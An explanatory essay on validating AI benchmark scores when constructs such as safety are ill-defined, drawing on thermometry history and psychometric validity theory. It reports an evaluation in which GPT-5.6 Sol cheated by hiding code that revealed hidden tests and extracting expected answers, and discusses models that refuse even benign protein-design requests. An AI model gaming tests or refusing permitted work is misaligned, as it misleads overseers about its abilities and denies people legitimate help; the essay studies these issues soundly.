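# Validating benchmark scores and proxy measures when the quantity being measured is not precisely defined

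## What it means to measure something that has no exact definition

A proxy measure is something people measure in place of the quantity they care about. Exam marks stand in for knowledge of a subject, and a single blood test can stand in for a patient's blood sugar over several months. In artificial intelligence the usual proxy is a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks and a scoring rule that developers use to compare models. A benchmark score usually matters as evidence about a construct, an attribute such as reasoning ability or safety that nobody can observe directly and that people infer from behaviour or test results. Validation means finding out whether a score supports the interpretation people put on it.

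Validating a score is easiest when everyone knows exactly what it should reflect. *When high scores don't mean high intelligence*, by Bean, Hafner and colleagues, describes how AI evaluation has moved over the past decade from measuring things like accuracy in recognising handwritten digits to measuring "reasoning" and "harmlessness", terms that people often use to mean different things.

### Two benchmarks taken apart

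*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a longer study by an overlapping group, divides any benchmark into a phenomenon (the paper's word for the construct), a task, a metric and a claim. Its worked example is GSM8K, a widely used mathematics benchmark. The phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, and the task is to give short answers to grade-school word problems. The metric is exact match, so an answer counts as correct only if it agrees with the reference answer. The claim is whatever someone concludes about the model from its percentage score.

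A GSM8K score can be a poor measure of logical reasoning for several reasons. "Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems", the paper that introduced the benchmark, acknowledges that word problems require reading comprehension as well as logic. They also require arithmetic, so a model that reasons well but multiplies badly loses marks. The paper's own model had a calculator, but other people who run the benchmark may not provide one, and their scores then measure something different. Models also do markedly worse on newly written problems of the same kind, probably because some of the originals had leaked into their training data. Bean and colleagues still judge GSM8K a generally valid measure of performance on grade-school maths questions, but they doubt claims that extend from maths problems to logical reasoning in general.

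GSM8K is a fairly easy case, since most people agree on what counts as solving a school maths problem. Safety scores are harder. HELM Safety is a public leaderboard that averages five benchmarks into one number per model. One of the five is HarmBench, a set of prompts that try to draw harmful behaviour out of a model. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) audits HarmBench. Of the 398 prompts in the analysis, 199 ask directly for something harmful, 99 wrap the request in a longer scenario, and 100 ask the model to reproduce copyrighted text. Two other language models grade each response on a five-point rubric, and HELM averages the grades.

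It is much less clear what phenomenon HarmBench measures. HELM's blog post presents it as a measure of how well jailbreaking techniques (ways of writing prompts to get around a model's safeguards) work, in which case the score would describe attacks. The same post groups HarmBench under an "LM evaluated harmfulness score", which suggests that the score describes outputs. Stewart and colleagues propose a third reading, "harmful refusal", meaning a model's tendency to decline harmful requests, but they state that this is their own hypothesis. Readers of the leaderboard commonly take the overall score as a measure of how safe a model is.

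Stewart and colleagues describe the gap in terms of data, claim and warrant. The data are the passes and fails on individual prompts. The claim is that a higher-scoring model refuses harmful requests more consistently. The warrant connecting them is that one construct drives all the responses, which needs to be shown. The mix of prompts gives some reason for doubt. Copyright accounts for 100 of them and chemical or biological harm for 56, so in a plain average a model's willingness to recite protected text counts nearly twice as much as its willingness to help with a chemical or biological attack. That weighting might be defensible, but it is hard to see the resulting average as a measure of one attribute.

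A model's refusal rate is only a rough measure of how harmless it is. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) reports two rates for the language model GPT-6-Luna when the researchers put their requests to it directly. A keyword detector found explicit refusals in 46.0% of responses, and the attack succeeded in only 2.7%. At least half of the responses were therefore neither refusals nor successful harmful answers. The model looks permissive when judged by its refusal rate, even though its attack success rate makes it look almost perfectly safe.

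### Four ways to lack an exact definition

People say that nobody has exactly defined a quantity in several quite different situations, and the evidence that would help is different in each.

A quantity can be well defined and still be hard to measure. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, mention the extent to which a system regurgitates pieces of its training data. Once we specify how long a matching passage must be, this quantity has a true value. Measuring it is difficult in practice because outsiders rarely have the training data and nobody can try every prompt.

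Other quantities have no meaning apart from the procedure that measures them. To find the Rockwell C hardness of a piece of steel, a technician presses a diamond cone into it under a set load and converts the depth of the dent into a number. There is no separate Rockwell hardness that the number approximates. The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM) lists Rockwell hardness and the octane number of fuel among the quantities defined by a conventional procedure, in its vocabulary entry for *ordinal quantity*. Such numbers can only be used to rank samples, so steel at 60 is harder than steel at 30, but it makes no sense to call it twice as hard.

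A concept can also be vague or contested, as democracy and ideology are. Social scientists have measured both for decades, and Wallach and colleagues borrow their method. It starts with the background concept, which is the loose set of meanings people attach to a word, and narrows it to a systematized concept, an explicit definition that ties the word to things one can observe. Their example is text that demeans social groups. An evaluator first chooses the groups, say women, people over 40 and people with disabilities. The evaluator then lists the linguistic patterns that count as demeaning, such as equating a group with an animal, an object or a disease, and counts how often they occur. A colleague may object that the list leaves out common slurs. Better counting would not answer this objection, because it is about the definition. The evaluator also cannot settle the matter by checking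 the results against the right answers, because concepts like this have no labels that everyone agrees on.

JCGM calls the uncertainty that comes from the limited detail in a definition "definitional uncertainty", and treats it as the practical minimum uncertainty for any measurement of the quantity defined. It can be large. In *RefusalBench*, a preprint from the company Applied Scientific Intelligence, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) gave 141 prompts about protein design to 19 models and had other language models sort the responses on a five-step scale from compliance to refusal. The models refused 30.2% of the time if only direct and indirect refusals count, and 47.3% if hedged, partial answers and non-responses count too. Both figures come from the same responses, so better judging would not close the 17-point gap. (Weidener and colleagues define their headline rate in two ways,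 once as direct refusals plus non-responses and once as direct plus indirect refusals.) The choice of definition greatly affects the refusal rate here but hardly changes the ranking of the models, since the strict and lenient counts have a rank correlation of 0.997.

Some measures, such as the HELM Safety average, are composites of unlike parts. A model that scores 0.80 on all five benchmarks has the same average as one that scores 1.00 on four and zero on the fifth. Stewart and colleagues accept that a composite can still rank models by overall safety, and that this is enough for some purposes. But it cannot show that one model is safer than another on any particular attribute, and safety decisions often depend on a particular attribute.

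People disagree about what safety means, and most scores used to represent it are composites. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) surveys fifty-six benchmarks and reports that the creators of safety-related ones variously say they measure safety refusal, over-refusal (declining harmless requests), content moderation, fairness and "advanced AI risks". A model could improve on safety refusal by getting worse on over-refusal.

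If safety were defined by its test, as Rockwell hardness is, a score would only need to be reproducible across laboratories. If it were like regurgitation, an evaluator could obtain the true value in a few cases and check the proxy against it. A contested concept allows neither approach until someone chooses a definition, and the evidence then applies only to that definition. If the concept is a composite, evidence for one part does not validate the rest. Evaluators may be tempted to say that a benchmark defines its own quantity when someone questions it, and to read the score as safety the rest of the time. Narrower attributes may be easier to validate. Stewart and colleagues regard harmful refusal as a strong candidate for a real construct because an identifiable training process produces it.

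### Reliability and validity

Reliability is the consistency of a score across repeated measurements. Validity is the degree to which evidence and theory support a stated interpretation and use of the score. In *Evidence for Test Validation*, Sireci and Benítez (2023) take this definition of validity from the standards that American professional associations publish for educational and psychological tests, and conclude that a test can be valid for one purpose and invalid for another. Some theorists want to leave use out of the definition and ask only whether the test measures what it should.

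RefusalBench provides a numerical example of a score that is reliable but not valid. Its prompts come in 47 matched sets of three, and each set poses one protein-design task with three targets: a harmless human protein, a protein from a dangerous pathogen, and a "dual-use" target such as a toxin, which has legitimate research uses but could also be used in a weapon. Every model answered every prompt five times. The figures below are the strict refusal rates that Weidener and colleagues report for four of the models.

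| Model | Benign prompts | Dual-use prompts | Difference (points) | All prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% | 3.8 | 94.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100.0% | 23.4 | 90.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 32.9% | 100.0% | 67.1 | 75.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% | 78.7 | 46.3% |

Kimi K2.6 refuses almost every prompt. Its score is reliable because it is so close to the maximum that, if someone ran the 141 prompts again, chance would typically shift the total by no more than about two points. But if a buyer reads the score as a sign that the model recognises biological risk, it has almost no validity, because the model refuses 95.3% of the risky prompts and 91.5% of the harmless ones and so barely tells them apart. Grok 4.20 separates risky from harmless prompts best of all the models, yet it ranks only seventh by refusal rate.

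Kimi's score might be good enough for another purpose. Weidener and colleagues also wrote 15 prompts that any well-behaved model should refuse, and Kimi and Grok each refused them in all 75 trials, so either model would satisfy someone who only wants plainly dangerous requests blocked. The difference column is also open to argument. The dual-use prompts keep a legitimate research setting, so anyone who counts every refusal of them as correct is assuming a view of what safety requires. But a score with very low reliability is useless for any purpose, because one that changes at random from one run to the next carries no information.

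Sireci and Benítez list five sources of evidence for validity. Evidence from test content comes from experts who judge whether the items represent the construct. Evidence from response processes concerns how people arrive at their answers. For example, interviews about one quality-of-life questionnaire showed that Spanish respondents counted extended relatives as "family", while Dutch respondents thought of their household. Internal structure is the pattern of answers across items, which may or may not be consistent with a single attribute. Relations to other variables include agreement with measures of the same construct, difference from measures of other constructs, and the match with a criterion, meaning an outcome or an accepted measure. The last source is the consequences of using the test. Sireci and Benítez hold that no single source is sufficient, so whoever wants to use a test must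 combine them into an argument for that use. Measurement science also uses round-robin tests, in which several laboratories measure the same item independently, and reference materials, which are stable items with assigned values on which a laboratory can check its procedure.

### How often benchmark papers supply the evidence

*Measuring what Matters*, published by Bean and colleagues at the NeurIPS machine learning conference, is a systematic review of this question. They searched 46,114 articles from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing for keywords related to language model benchmarks, which left 2,189. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, then screened titles and abstracts and removed papers that introduced no new benchmark, needed audio or video, or were mainly about something else, leaving 522. In a check on 50 papers, the model wrongly removed one of the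 nine that belonged in the review, so some benchmarks are probably missing. Twenty-nine expert reviewers read the 522 papers and kept 445.

One reviewer coded each paper with a questionnaire on its phenomenon, task, metric and claims, and a second reviewer mapped the answers onto standard options. To see how far the coding depended on the coder, two people independently coded 46 of the papers. Across 30 questions they agreed 68.1% of the time, for a mean kappa of 0.524. Kappa corrects agreement for luck. The version here is

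κ = (P − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k),

where P is the share of cases in which the coders agreed and k is the number of possible answers, so that 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. A mean of 0.524 is moderate.

By this coding, 78.2% of the papers define the phenomenon they measure, and 47.8% of those definitions are contested. Alignment benchmarks, which test whether models behave as people intend, often measure contested phenomena such as "harmlessness". The phenomenon is a composite in 61.2% of papers. Of all the papers, 53.4% give evidence that their benchmark is valid, 35.2% compare it with other benchmarks of similar phenomena, and 16.0% report an uncertainty estimate or statistical test.

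Some of these numbers are less reliable than the averages suggest. The two coders agreed on whether a paper explicitly defines its phenomenon in 53.7% of cases, which with two possible answers is barely better than chance (kappa 0.073). Kappa was 0.317 for whether a definition is contested and 0.305 for whether authors assess the validity of their own benchmark. In their article for general readers, Bean and colleagues write that about half of the papers lacked a clear definition, whereas the review implies 21.8%. The meaning of "defined" seems to be unclear itself, so the 78.2% is best taken as a rough indication. The figure for statistical tests should be more reliable, since a reader can look for error bars, but the published list of agreement by question has no entry for it.

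The corpus ends in 2024 and contains only peer-reviewed conference papers. Bean and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves out benchmarks AI companies release themselves. The percentages therefore describe academic practice up to 2024 and may be too high or too low for the tests developers run on their newest models.

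## Theories of what makes such a measurement valid

Checking a thermometer requires knowing the true temperature of something, which requires a thermometer. Safety benchmarks have the same problem, because checking their scores against the true safety of a few models requires already knowing what the benchmarks are meant to measure. Physicists solved this problem for temperature, and Hasok Chang, a historian and philosopher of science, reconstructs how they did it in *Inventing Temperature* (2004).

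### How thermometry got out of the circle

NYU's course notes on the book *Inventing Temperature* describe the problem of measuring a quantity X, such as temperature, that we cannot observe directly. We have to infer X from something we can observe, Y, such as the height of a column of mercury. The inference requires a law, X = f(Y). To establish that law by experiment, we would need to know both X and Y in a range of cases, but we cannot observe X.

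This caused practical trouble because liquids expand at different rates. Three thermometers filled with mercury, alcohol and water can each be marked 0 in freezing water and 100 in boiling water, with equal degrees in between. In a bath where the mercury thermometer reads 50, the alcohol one reads 44 and the water one reads 26. If the bath has one temperature, at least two of the thermometers are wrong, but we can't tell which from the readings.

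In 1772 Jean-André De Luc, a Genevan scientist, tried to calculate true temperatures. He reasoned that a mixture of equal amounts of ice-cold and boiling water had to be halfway between the two, which was 40 on his scale, where water boiled at 80. At that point a mercury thermometer read 38.6, an alcohol one 33.7 and a water one 19.2, so De Luc chose mercury as the most accurate. But his calculation is correct only if water needs the same amount of heat for every degree it warms. René-Just Haüy argued in 1803 that such mixtures were cooler than De Luc supposed, and John Dalton argued in 1808 that they were hotter. De Luc's test depended on his theory of heat, which nobody could check without a trustworthy thermometer.

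Henri Victor Regnault, a French physicist who published his results in 1847, required only that thermometers of the same type agree with each other when details of their construction vary. This property is called comparability. Mercury thermometers failed this test because their readings depended on the glass used.

| Air thermometer (°C) | Mercury in Choisy-le-Roi crystal | Mercury in ordinary glass |
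|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100.00 | 100.00 |
| 200 | 201.25 | 199.70 |
| 300 | 305.72 | 301.08 |
| 350 | 360.50 | 354.00 |

Air thermometers passed the test. Regnault compared two that held air at different densities, with pressures of about 763 and 583 millimetres of mercury at the freezing point. Their readings never differed by more than 0.29 degrees between the freezing point and about 340 °C. Not all other gases behaved like air. At 320 °C, a thermometer filled with sulfuric acid gas differed from an air thermometer by almost 3 degrees.

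Regnault did not show that air expands evenly with temperature, and NYU's notes on a later chapter add that his tests stopped at around 340 °C. His criterion, comparability, also rests on an assumption Chang calls the principle of single value, which is that a real physical property has no more than one definite value in a given situation. Comparability can eliminate a bad instrument, but it cannot decide between two types of instrument when those of each type agree among themselves and the two types disagree. Regnault also used mercury thermometers inside his apparatus to measure the temperature of the air in some thin connecting tubes. Chang defends this because the tubes held little air, so errors there hardly mattered, and because the test applied to the final readings however Regnault obtained them. Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* calls comparability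 a minimal condition for treating something as a measurable quantity, and notes that somebody still had to judge when the agreement was good enough.

The correction came from theory. In 1854 William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, defined temperature without mentioning any particular substance. He imagined a perfectly reversible engine that takes in heat Q₁ at one temperature and gives out heat Q₂ at another, and set

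T₁ / T₂ = Q₁ / Q₂.

Nobody can build such an engine. But the theory implies that a thermometer filled with an ideal gas would read Thomson's temperature exactly, and real gases come close to ideal ones. Thomson and James Joule forced real gases through a narrow opening, where an ideal gas would keep its temperature and a real one cools slightly. From the cooling, they worked out how far each gas departs from the ideal. The corrections were small. According to the NYU notes, an air thermometer reads about 0.04 degrees high at 40 °C and about 0.41 degrees low at 300 °C.

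Even this step contains a circle. Hugh Callendar and Henri Le Chatelier, whose treatment the notes date to 1887, wrote the gas law as pv = (1 − φ)RT, where φ is the correction for a real gas. To estimate φ from the experiments they needed the true temperature T, and they only had readings from an uncorrected air thermometer. They used those readings anyway and got

φ = 0.001173 (p/p₀)(T₀/T)³,

where p₀ is standard pressure and T₀ is the temperature of melting ice. They could then recalibrate the thermometer with this φ and repeat the process. The circle does little harm because φ is tiny. Suppose the air thermometer is wrong by one part in a thousand. The cube turns that into an error of three parts in a thousand in φ, but φ itself is only about 0.0012, so the recalibrated gas law is off by roughly four parts in a million. Each pass shrinks the error. Chang's name for this is epistemic iteration,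 which The HPS Podcast explains as beginning from an imperfect position and using the results of inquiry to correct it. He does not think that every step needs its own proof, as long as each stage improves on the one before. Someone does have to show that the corrections really get smaller, and for every gas.

### Does behaviour offer the same foothold?

Several things made this possible. Two thermometers can sit in the same bath, so any disagreement between them comes from the instruments. Melting ice and boiling water give points that anyone can reproduce, once they learn to control how the water boils. Before there were instruments, people could feel that one thing was hotter than another, which gave them a rough ordering to start from. The theory of heat connected temperature to pressure, volume and work. Sherry (2011), in *Thermoscopes, thermometers, and the foundations of measurement*,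 gives much of the credit to Joseph Black, whose work around 1760 made it possible to distinguish a thermometer, which shows how much hotter one thing is than another, from a thermoscope, which shows only that it is hotter.

Psychologists have tried to find an equivalent. The best early attempt is Gustav Fechner's measurement of sensation, published in 1860. Ernst Heinrich Weber had found that the smallest noticeable increase in a stimulus is a constant fraction of the stimulus, ΔR/R = c. Fechner assumed that all such just noticeable steps are equal increments of sensation. Each step then multiplies the stimulus by 1 + c, so the number of steps from a starting stimulus R₀ up to R is

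n = log(R/R₀) / log(1 + c),

and sensation grows with the logarithm of the stimulus. If c were 0.1, doubling the stimulus would take about seven steps. The physicist Norman Campbell objected that nobody can lay two sensations end to end as one can two rods, so the experiments show an order of sensations and nothing that justifies adding them. Whoever is right, Fechner at least had a lamp or a weight that he could adjust and measure independently.

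*Epistemic circularity and measurement validity in quantitative psychology* (2024) gives two reasons why psychology has a weaker basis for measurement than physics. First, observers can agree on where a column of mercury stands, whereas much psychological measurement relies on people's reports of states that only they can perceive. Second, the theories supposed to connect a construct, the mental phenomenon and the questionnaire score are still underdeveloped, so the same score can be interpreted in different ways. *The Problem of Coordination and the Pursuit of Structural Constraints in Psychology* goes further and attributes some of the field's slow progress to its failure to acknowledge the coordination problem that thermometry had to solve. Eronen (2024) observes that this criticism has produced plenty of discussion among theorists but few if any practical consequences.

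Language models are easier to test than people in some respects. Everyone can read the output, and a laboratory can give the same model the same prompt a thousand times without earlier attempts affecting later ones. Evaluators can therefore use Regnault's method of varying how a test is constructed and checking whether the scores stay about the same. For a safety test, they can write new prompts of the same kind or replace the model that grades the answers. Round-robin tests extend this check to different laboratories.

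The other starting points are missing for safety. There is no model that everyone agrees is exactly half safe. The principle of single value also looks doubtful, since a composite of unlike parts may not have a single value for tests to measure. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (Perrier, 2025) adds that AI systems change with further training and behave differently in different contexts, so when two results disagree it can be hard to tell whether the instrument or the thing being measured has changed. There is also no theory that relates safety to other quantities precisely enough to supply a correction like Thomson's.

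### If the procedure is the definition

In 1927 the American physicist Percy Bridgman avoided the circularity by denying that there is anything beyond the procedure to get right. A concept, he wrote, "is synonymous with the corresponding set of operations", a view known as operationalism. On this view, length measured with a ruler and length measured by timing electromagnetic pulses are strictly two quantities, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* calls "length-1" and "length-2". Rockwell hardness fits operationalism well because it is defined by the procedure used to test it.

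For a strict operationalist, "safer" on a benchmark just means "scored higher" on it. The claim "model A is safer than model B because it scored higher" then means only that A scored higher because it scored higher, which is true but gives nobody a reason to prefer A. On this view, if the benchmark's maintainers replace the judge model, they begin measuring a different quantity, and earlier scores have no bearing on it.

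A procedure that defines its own quantity can never be wrong, which critics of operationalism consider a flaw. Realists, who hold that measurement estimates a property that exists independently, argue that this would make scientific practice senseless, because physicists try to reduce measurement error, and error is a difference from a true value. Carl Hempel added that creating a new concept for every new procedure leaves science without simple, general theories.

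Bridgman accepted from the start that two procedures may share a name as long as their results agree within experimental error, but he warned against assuming that they will also agree where nobody has checked. He later stopped presenting operationalism as a complete theory of meaning, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Measurement in Science*, and Chang defends a moderate version about how scientists extend a concept to new situations. The moderate version is good advice for benchmarks. If two safety tests agree on chat models, researchers have a reason to use one word for both there, but they should check the agreement again before applying the word to agents that can run code. The strict version is consistent, but hardly anyone who quotes a safety score would accept it, because they want to use the score to predict how the model will behave outside the test.

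### Meaning from a network of laws

Psychologists in the 1950s wanted to keep talking about attributes such as anxiety without reducing them to a test. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) argue that when no outcome or set of test items fully defines an attribute, the researcher has to ask which construct accounts for the scores. For example, a researcher who studies hunger may record the hours since an animal last ate, but will not define hunger as elapsed time, because that ignores how much energy the animal has used.

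Cronbach and Meehl illustrate construct validation with an invented test, X, whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. Using X to predict sweating requires no theory. But if someone claims that X measures proneness to anxiety, other explanations become relevant, such as academic ambition. In the example, X also correlates at 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness, at 0.55 with the loss of mental efficiency under painful electric shocks, and at 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale. It has almost no correlation with social class or career aims. A theory of anxiety predicts this pattern, but ambition does not explain it. Cronbach and Meehl call the system of lawful relations among constructs and observations a nomological network. Trochim's *The Nomological Network* defines "nomological" as "lawful".

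The network may eventually justify trusting a measure over the standard first used to validate it. Cronbach and Meehl cite the thermometer, which people first trusted because it roughly matched how hot things felt, and which they now trust over their own sense of temperature. Alfred Binet's intelligence scale was first accepted because it agreed with teachers' judgments. By 1955, if a child had an IQ of 135 and three teachers called the child stupid, psychologists looked for what had misled the teachers.

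On this view, "model A is safer than model B" is a prediction about many things besides the benchmark. Model A should hold up better against new jailbreaks. A version of A from before its safety training should score lower. Scores should not just reflect answer length or how often the model refuses requests of any kind. Comparing A with its earlier version is like Cronbach and Meehl's example of comparing churchgoers with other people on a scale of attitudes to the church. Churchgoing does not define the attitude, but if the two groups scored the same, there would be serious doubt about the scale. Cronbach and Meehl would also distrust a scale that separated the groups perfectly, because the groups should overlap.

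The main difficulty with the theory is that a network can be too sparse to identify the construct. When two tests that should agree do not, Cronbach and Meehl concede, there is no way to know whether the fault lies in either test or in the idea of the construct. Physics has enough independent laws to narrow this down, but psychology often has only a handful of moderate correlations that several constructs would explain equally well. Schimmack finds in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few researchers follow the 1955 recommendations for building a network, so the construct validity of many popular measures is unknown. Cronbach and Meehl defend sparse networks by arguing that the same logic applies to a loose construct with a few simple propositions attached, and that constructs normally start out vague. That seems right as a defence of starting with a vague construct, but it does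 not justify confidence in one whose network nobody has filled in, which is the current state of safety.

### One judgement that includes consequences

In his 1989 chapter "Validity", the American psychologist Samuel Messick took a broader view. He argued that validity is one overall judgement of how well evidence and theory support the inferences people draw from a score and the actions they take on it. Evidence about content, outcomes and constructs all contributes to that judgement. On this view, validating a test includes examining the consequences of using it. Sireci and Benítez take a similar definition from the American testing standards.

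Benchmark scores have consequences. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) mentions that Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act refers to benchmarks as indicators for deciding which models pose systemic risk and so carry heavier legal duties. A follower of Messick, told that model A is safer because it scored higher, would ask what happens when people act on that claim. If buyers choose the model that refuses most, developers have a reason to train models to refuse more, and scientists with legitimate questions lose a useful tool. Kimi K2.6, which refused nearly everything Weidener and colleagues asked it, is an extreme case.

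Many theorists reply that accuracy and usefulness are separate matters. A thermometer does not become inaccurate because a hospital uses it to turn patients away. Using "validity" for both makes it harder to say what has gone wrong, and it holds test builders responsible for decisions that other people make. Messick's answer was that bad consequences count against validity only when they come from a flaw in the test, either because it leaves out part of the construct or because it picks up something irrelevant. The over-refusing model meets this condition because the harm comes from a test that contains dangerous prompts and no harmless ones, whereas the hospital case does not involve a flaw in the thermometer. Under this restriction, consequences help reveal faults in the measurement, and the remaining disagreement is largely about what the word "validity" should cover.

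### The attribute has to exist

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, thought the whole tradition was mistaken. They propose that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. They consider correlations with other attributes irrelevant to validity and think researchers should study the process that leads from the attribute to the score. McCullough (2017), in *The Concept of Validity is Much, Much Simpler Than You Think*, uses the two conditions to sort hard cases. In some, the trait probably exists but may not cause the variations in scores. In others, it is unclear whether the trait exists, and if it doesn't, no device can measure it.

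On Borsboom and colleagues' account, the sentence about models A and B reverses cause and effect. If the benchmark is valid, model A scored higher because it is safer. This claim can be tested, and it can fail in informative ways. For example, a model could score high on dangerous prompts because it refuses requests in general, rather than because it recognises danger. A real attribute would still cause the scores, but "safety" would be the wrong name for it.

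In *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, Borsboom and colleagues also argue that when a statistical model explains differences between people by an unobserved attribute, the causal relation does not automatically hold within any one person. The same caution should apply to language models. Even if one attribute explained why some of a hundred language models score higher than others, a developer who raised one model's score by further training would not necessarily have raised that attribute.

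The requirement that an attribute exist and cause the scores is open to an obvious charge of circularity, since researchers checking whether safety meets it need some access to safety other than the scores. For a contested concept, it is also not clear what it would mean for the attribute to exist before someone has chosen a definition. Borsboom and colleagues can reply that they are defining validity, not explaining how to establish it, and that a test can measure something before anyone can prove that it does. This is a fair reply, but evaluators still need the other theories for evidence. The causal requirement is still useful because it helps researchers decide what to test. They can retrain a model in a way that should change one attribute and watch whether the score moves, an experiment that psychologists can seldom run on people. Statistical tests of whether a single attribute lies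 behind a set of answers are another partial check.

### Validating an argument

Michael Kane, an American measurement theorist, starts from how people want to use the score. In "Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores" (2013), he asks anyone who proposes an interpretation or use to write out the inferences that lead to it and then find evidence for each one. These inferences typically go from the observed performance to a score, from the score to likely performance on similar tasks, from there to performance outside the test, and finally to a decision.

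For the two models, the chain would look something like this:

- The graders marked the responses correctly, so the scores reflect what the models wrote.
- Model A would also do better on other prompts of the same kind.
- Model A would also behave better with real users, including people who try harder than the benchmark does to get around its safeguards.
- A company should therefore deploy model A.

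A failure at one link does not invalidate the earlier ones. If graders are accurate and the result holds on new prompts, but real attackers use methods the benchmark doesn't include, the company still knows something about how the two models respond to the kind of prompt in the benchmark.

Kane accepts that modest claims need little evidence and ambitious ones need a lot. This seems to make validity easy to establish, because a developer can defend a modest interpretation, such as "performance on these 398 prompts", and let readers draw the larger conclusion. But defending the modest interpretation is enough only if it is the one people use, and people don't choose a model for its performance on 398 particular prompts. Borsboom's followers raise the deeper objection that an argument can be persuasive even if the attribute it mentions does not exist. Kane resists requiring a causal theory,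 partly because causal claims are so hard to establish. That difficulty is a better reason to be cautious about asserting a cause than to leave it out. If someone interprets a score as the result of a model's safety, Kane's own method requires them to defend that causal claim.

Kane's theory is the easiest to apply to benchmarks because evaluators can use it before anyone agrees on what safety is. However, it starts from a given interpretation of the score, and that interpretation can be too vague for any evidence to support or refute.

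### One model, three time horizons

Vagueness of that kind produces definitional uncertainty. The temperature of a room, for example, could mean the temperature at the floor or near the ceiling, at dawn or at noon. If those differ by four degrees, no thermometer, however good, can determine the room's temperature more closely than that until someone adds detail to the definition. JCGM notes in its *International Vocabulary of Metrology* that any change in the detail brings a different definitional uncertainty. It makes sense to speak of a single true value only when definitional uncertainty is negligible compared with the other components of the measurement uncertainty.

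In June 2026 METR, a nonprofit research group that tests AI models, published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in which the definition of success changed the result more than twentyfold (METR, 2026). The evaluation measured the model's 50% time horizon. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. It is not how long the model runs. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, the test used over 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a whole day.

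GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software setup. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using forbidden strategies instead of solving the task as intended. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon under three rules.

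| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

The top and bottom rows measure different things. The standard rule measures the length of task the model can complete while keeping to the rules, whereas counting cheating as success measures the length of task it can pass by any means. The two figures come from the same runs but differ by a factor of about 24. More runs would narrow the interval around each figure but would not bring the two closer together.

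Discarding the cheating attempts looks like a way to estimate what the model can do honestly. The standard rule may understate this, since a model that cheated might have been able to solve the task properly. The quantity is reasonably clear, but METR reports that discarding these attempts leaves no data for several informative long tasks, so every run on those tasks must have involved cheating. The missing data is why the interval reaches 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work. More data would help here, provided the model could be made to stop cheating.

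What counts as cheating is another source of uncertainty. METR has to detect cheating, and it thinks the wording of the prompts and task instructions affects how often it happens. METR does not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement of the model's capabilities. The figure above 270 hours is also far outside the range in which METR considers its tasks reliable, so it mostly shows that the tasks were too short for this way of counting.

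METR still reached a conclusion. It judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models at software and research tasks, because other benchmark scores and the long-term trend in AI capabilities pointed that way. This is the reasoning Cronbach and Meehl describe, in which one odd result has to fit with everything else known about the construct. It is only as strong as the other evidence, and OpenAI supplied those benchmark scores. (OpenAI also had the right to review the post before publication. METR says that the review dealt with confidential information and did not change its conclusions.)

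Kane's question about use helps to choose between the definitions. A company that wants to hand a week of programming to a model needs a score that measures honest work, so a program that passes only because it read the tests should count as a failure. Someone worried about what the model could accomplish against its developer's wishes needs a different score, which might reasonably count an exploit as a success because finding a way around restrictions is part of that ability.

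### How AI researchers have taken up these theories

Salaudeen and colleagues apply most of these ideas to AI evaluation. They first ask whether a claim is about a criterion, which can be measured directly, or about a construct. Suppose a system solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. The claim that it can also solve textbook linear algebra questions concerns a criterion, and it needs little further evidence because the two kinds of problem share techniques. The claim that it reasons as well as a human expert concerns a construct, and it needs far more evidence because human reasoning also includes common sense and the ability to adapt. The further a claim goes beyond what was measured, the more evidence it needs, which is close to Kane's view. Like Messick, they include consequences in validity, but they do not merge all kinds of validity into construct validity, and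 they cite Borsboom and colleagues as dissenters from the widely held view.

Wallach and colleagues want evaluators to define a loose concept explicitly before they build a test. Salaudeen and colleagues differ in emphasis, objecting that much work of this kind concentrates on designing better instruments and may lead people to discard useful evidence, since a benchmark that fails to measure reasoning can still support a narrower claim. That is sensible advice given how many benchmarks already exist, but METR's case shows why the definitional work cannot wait. "GPT-5.6 Sol has a time horizon of X hours" is already a modest claim about performance on a set of tasks, yet X had no usable value until someone decided what counts as completing a task.

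Perrier wants a formal measurement theory for AI that combines metrology and psychometrics with the representational theory of measurement. The representational theory treats a scale as a mapping from relations among things to relations among numbers. If one system is at least as capable as another, it must get a number at least as large. This works only if "at least as capable as" behaves like an order, which researchers can check before collecting any scores. Perrier also holds that what AI is depends on how people choose to measure it, a view close to Bridgman's.

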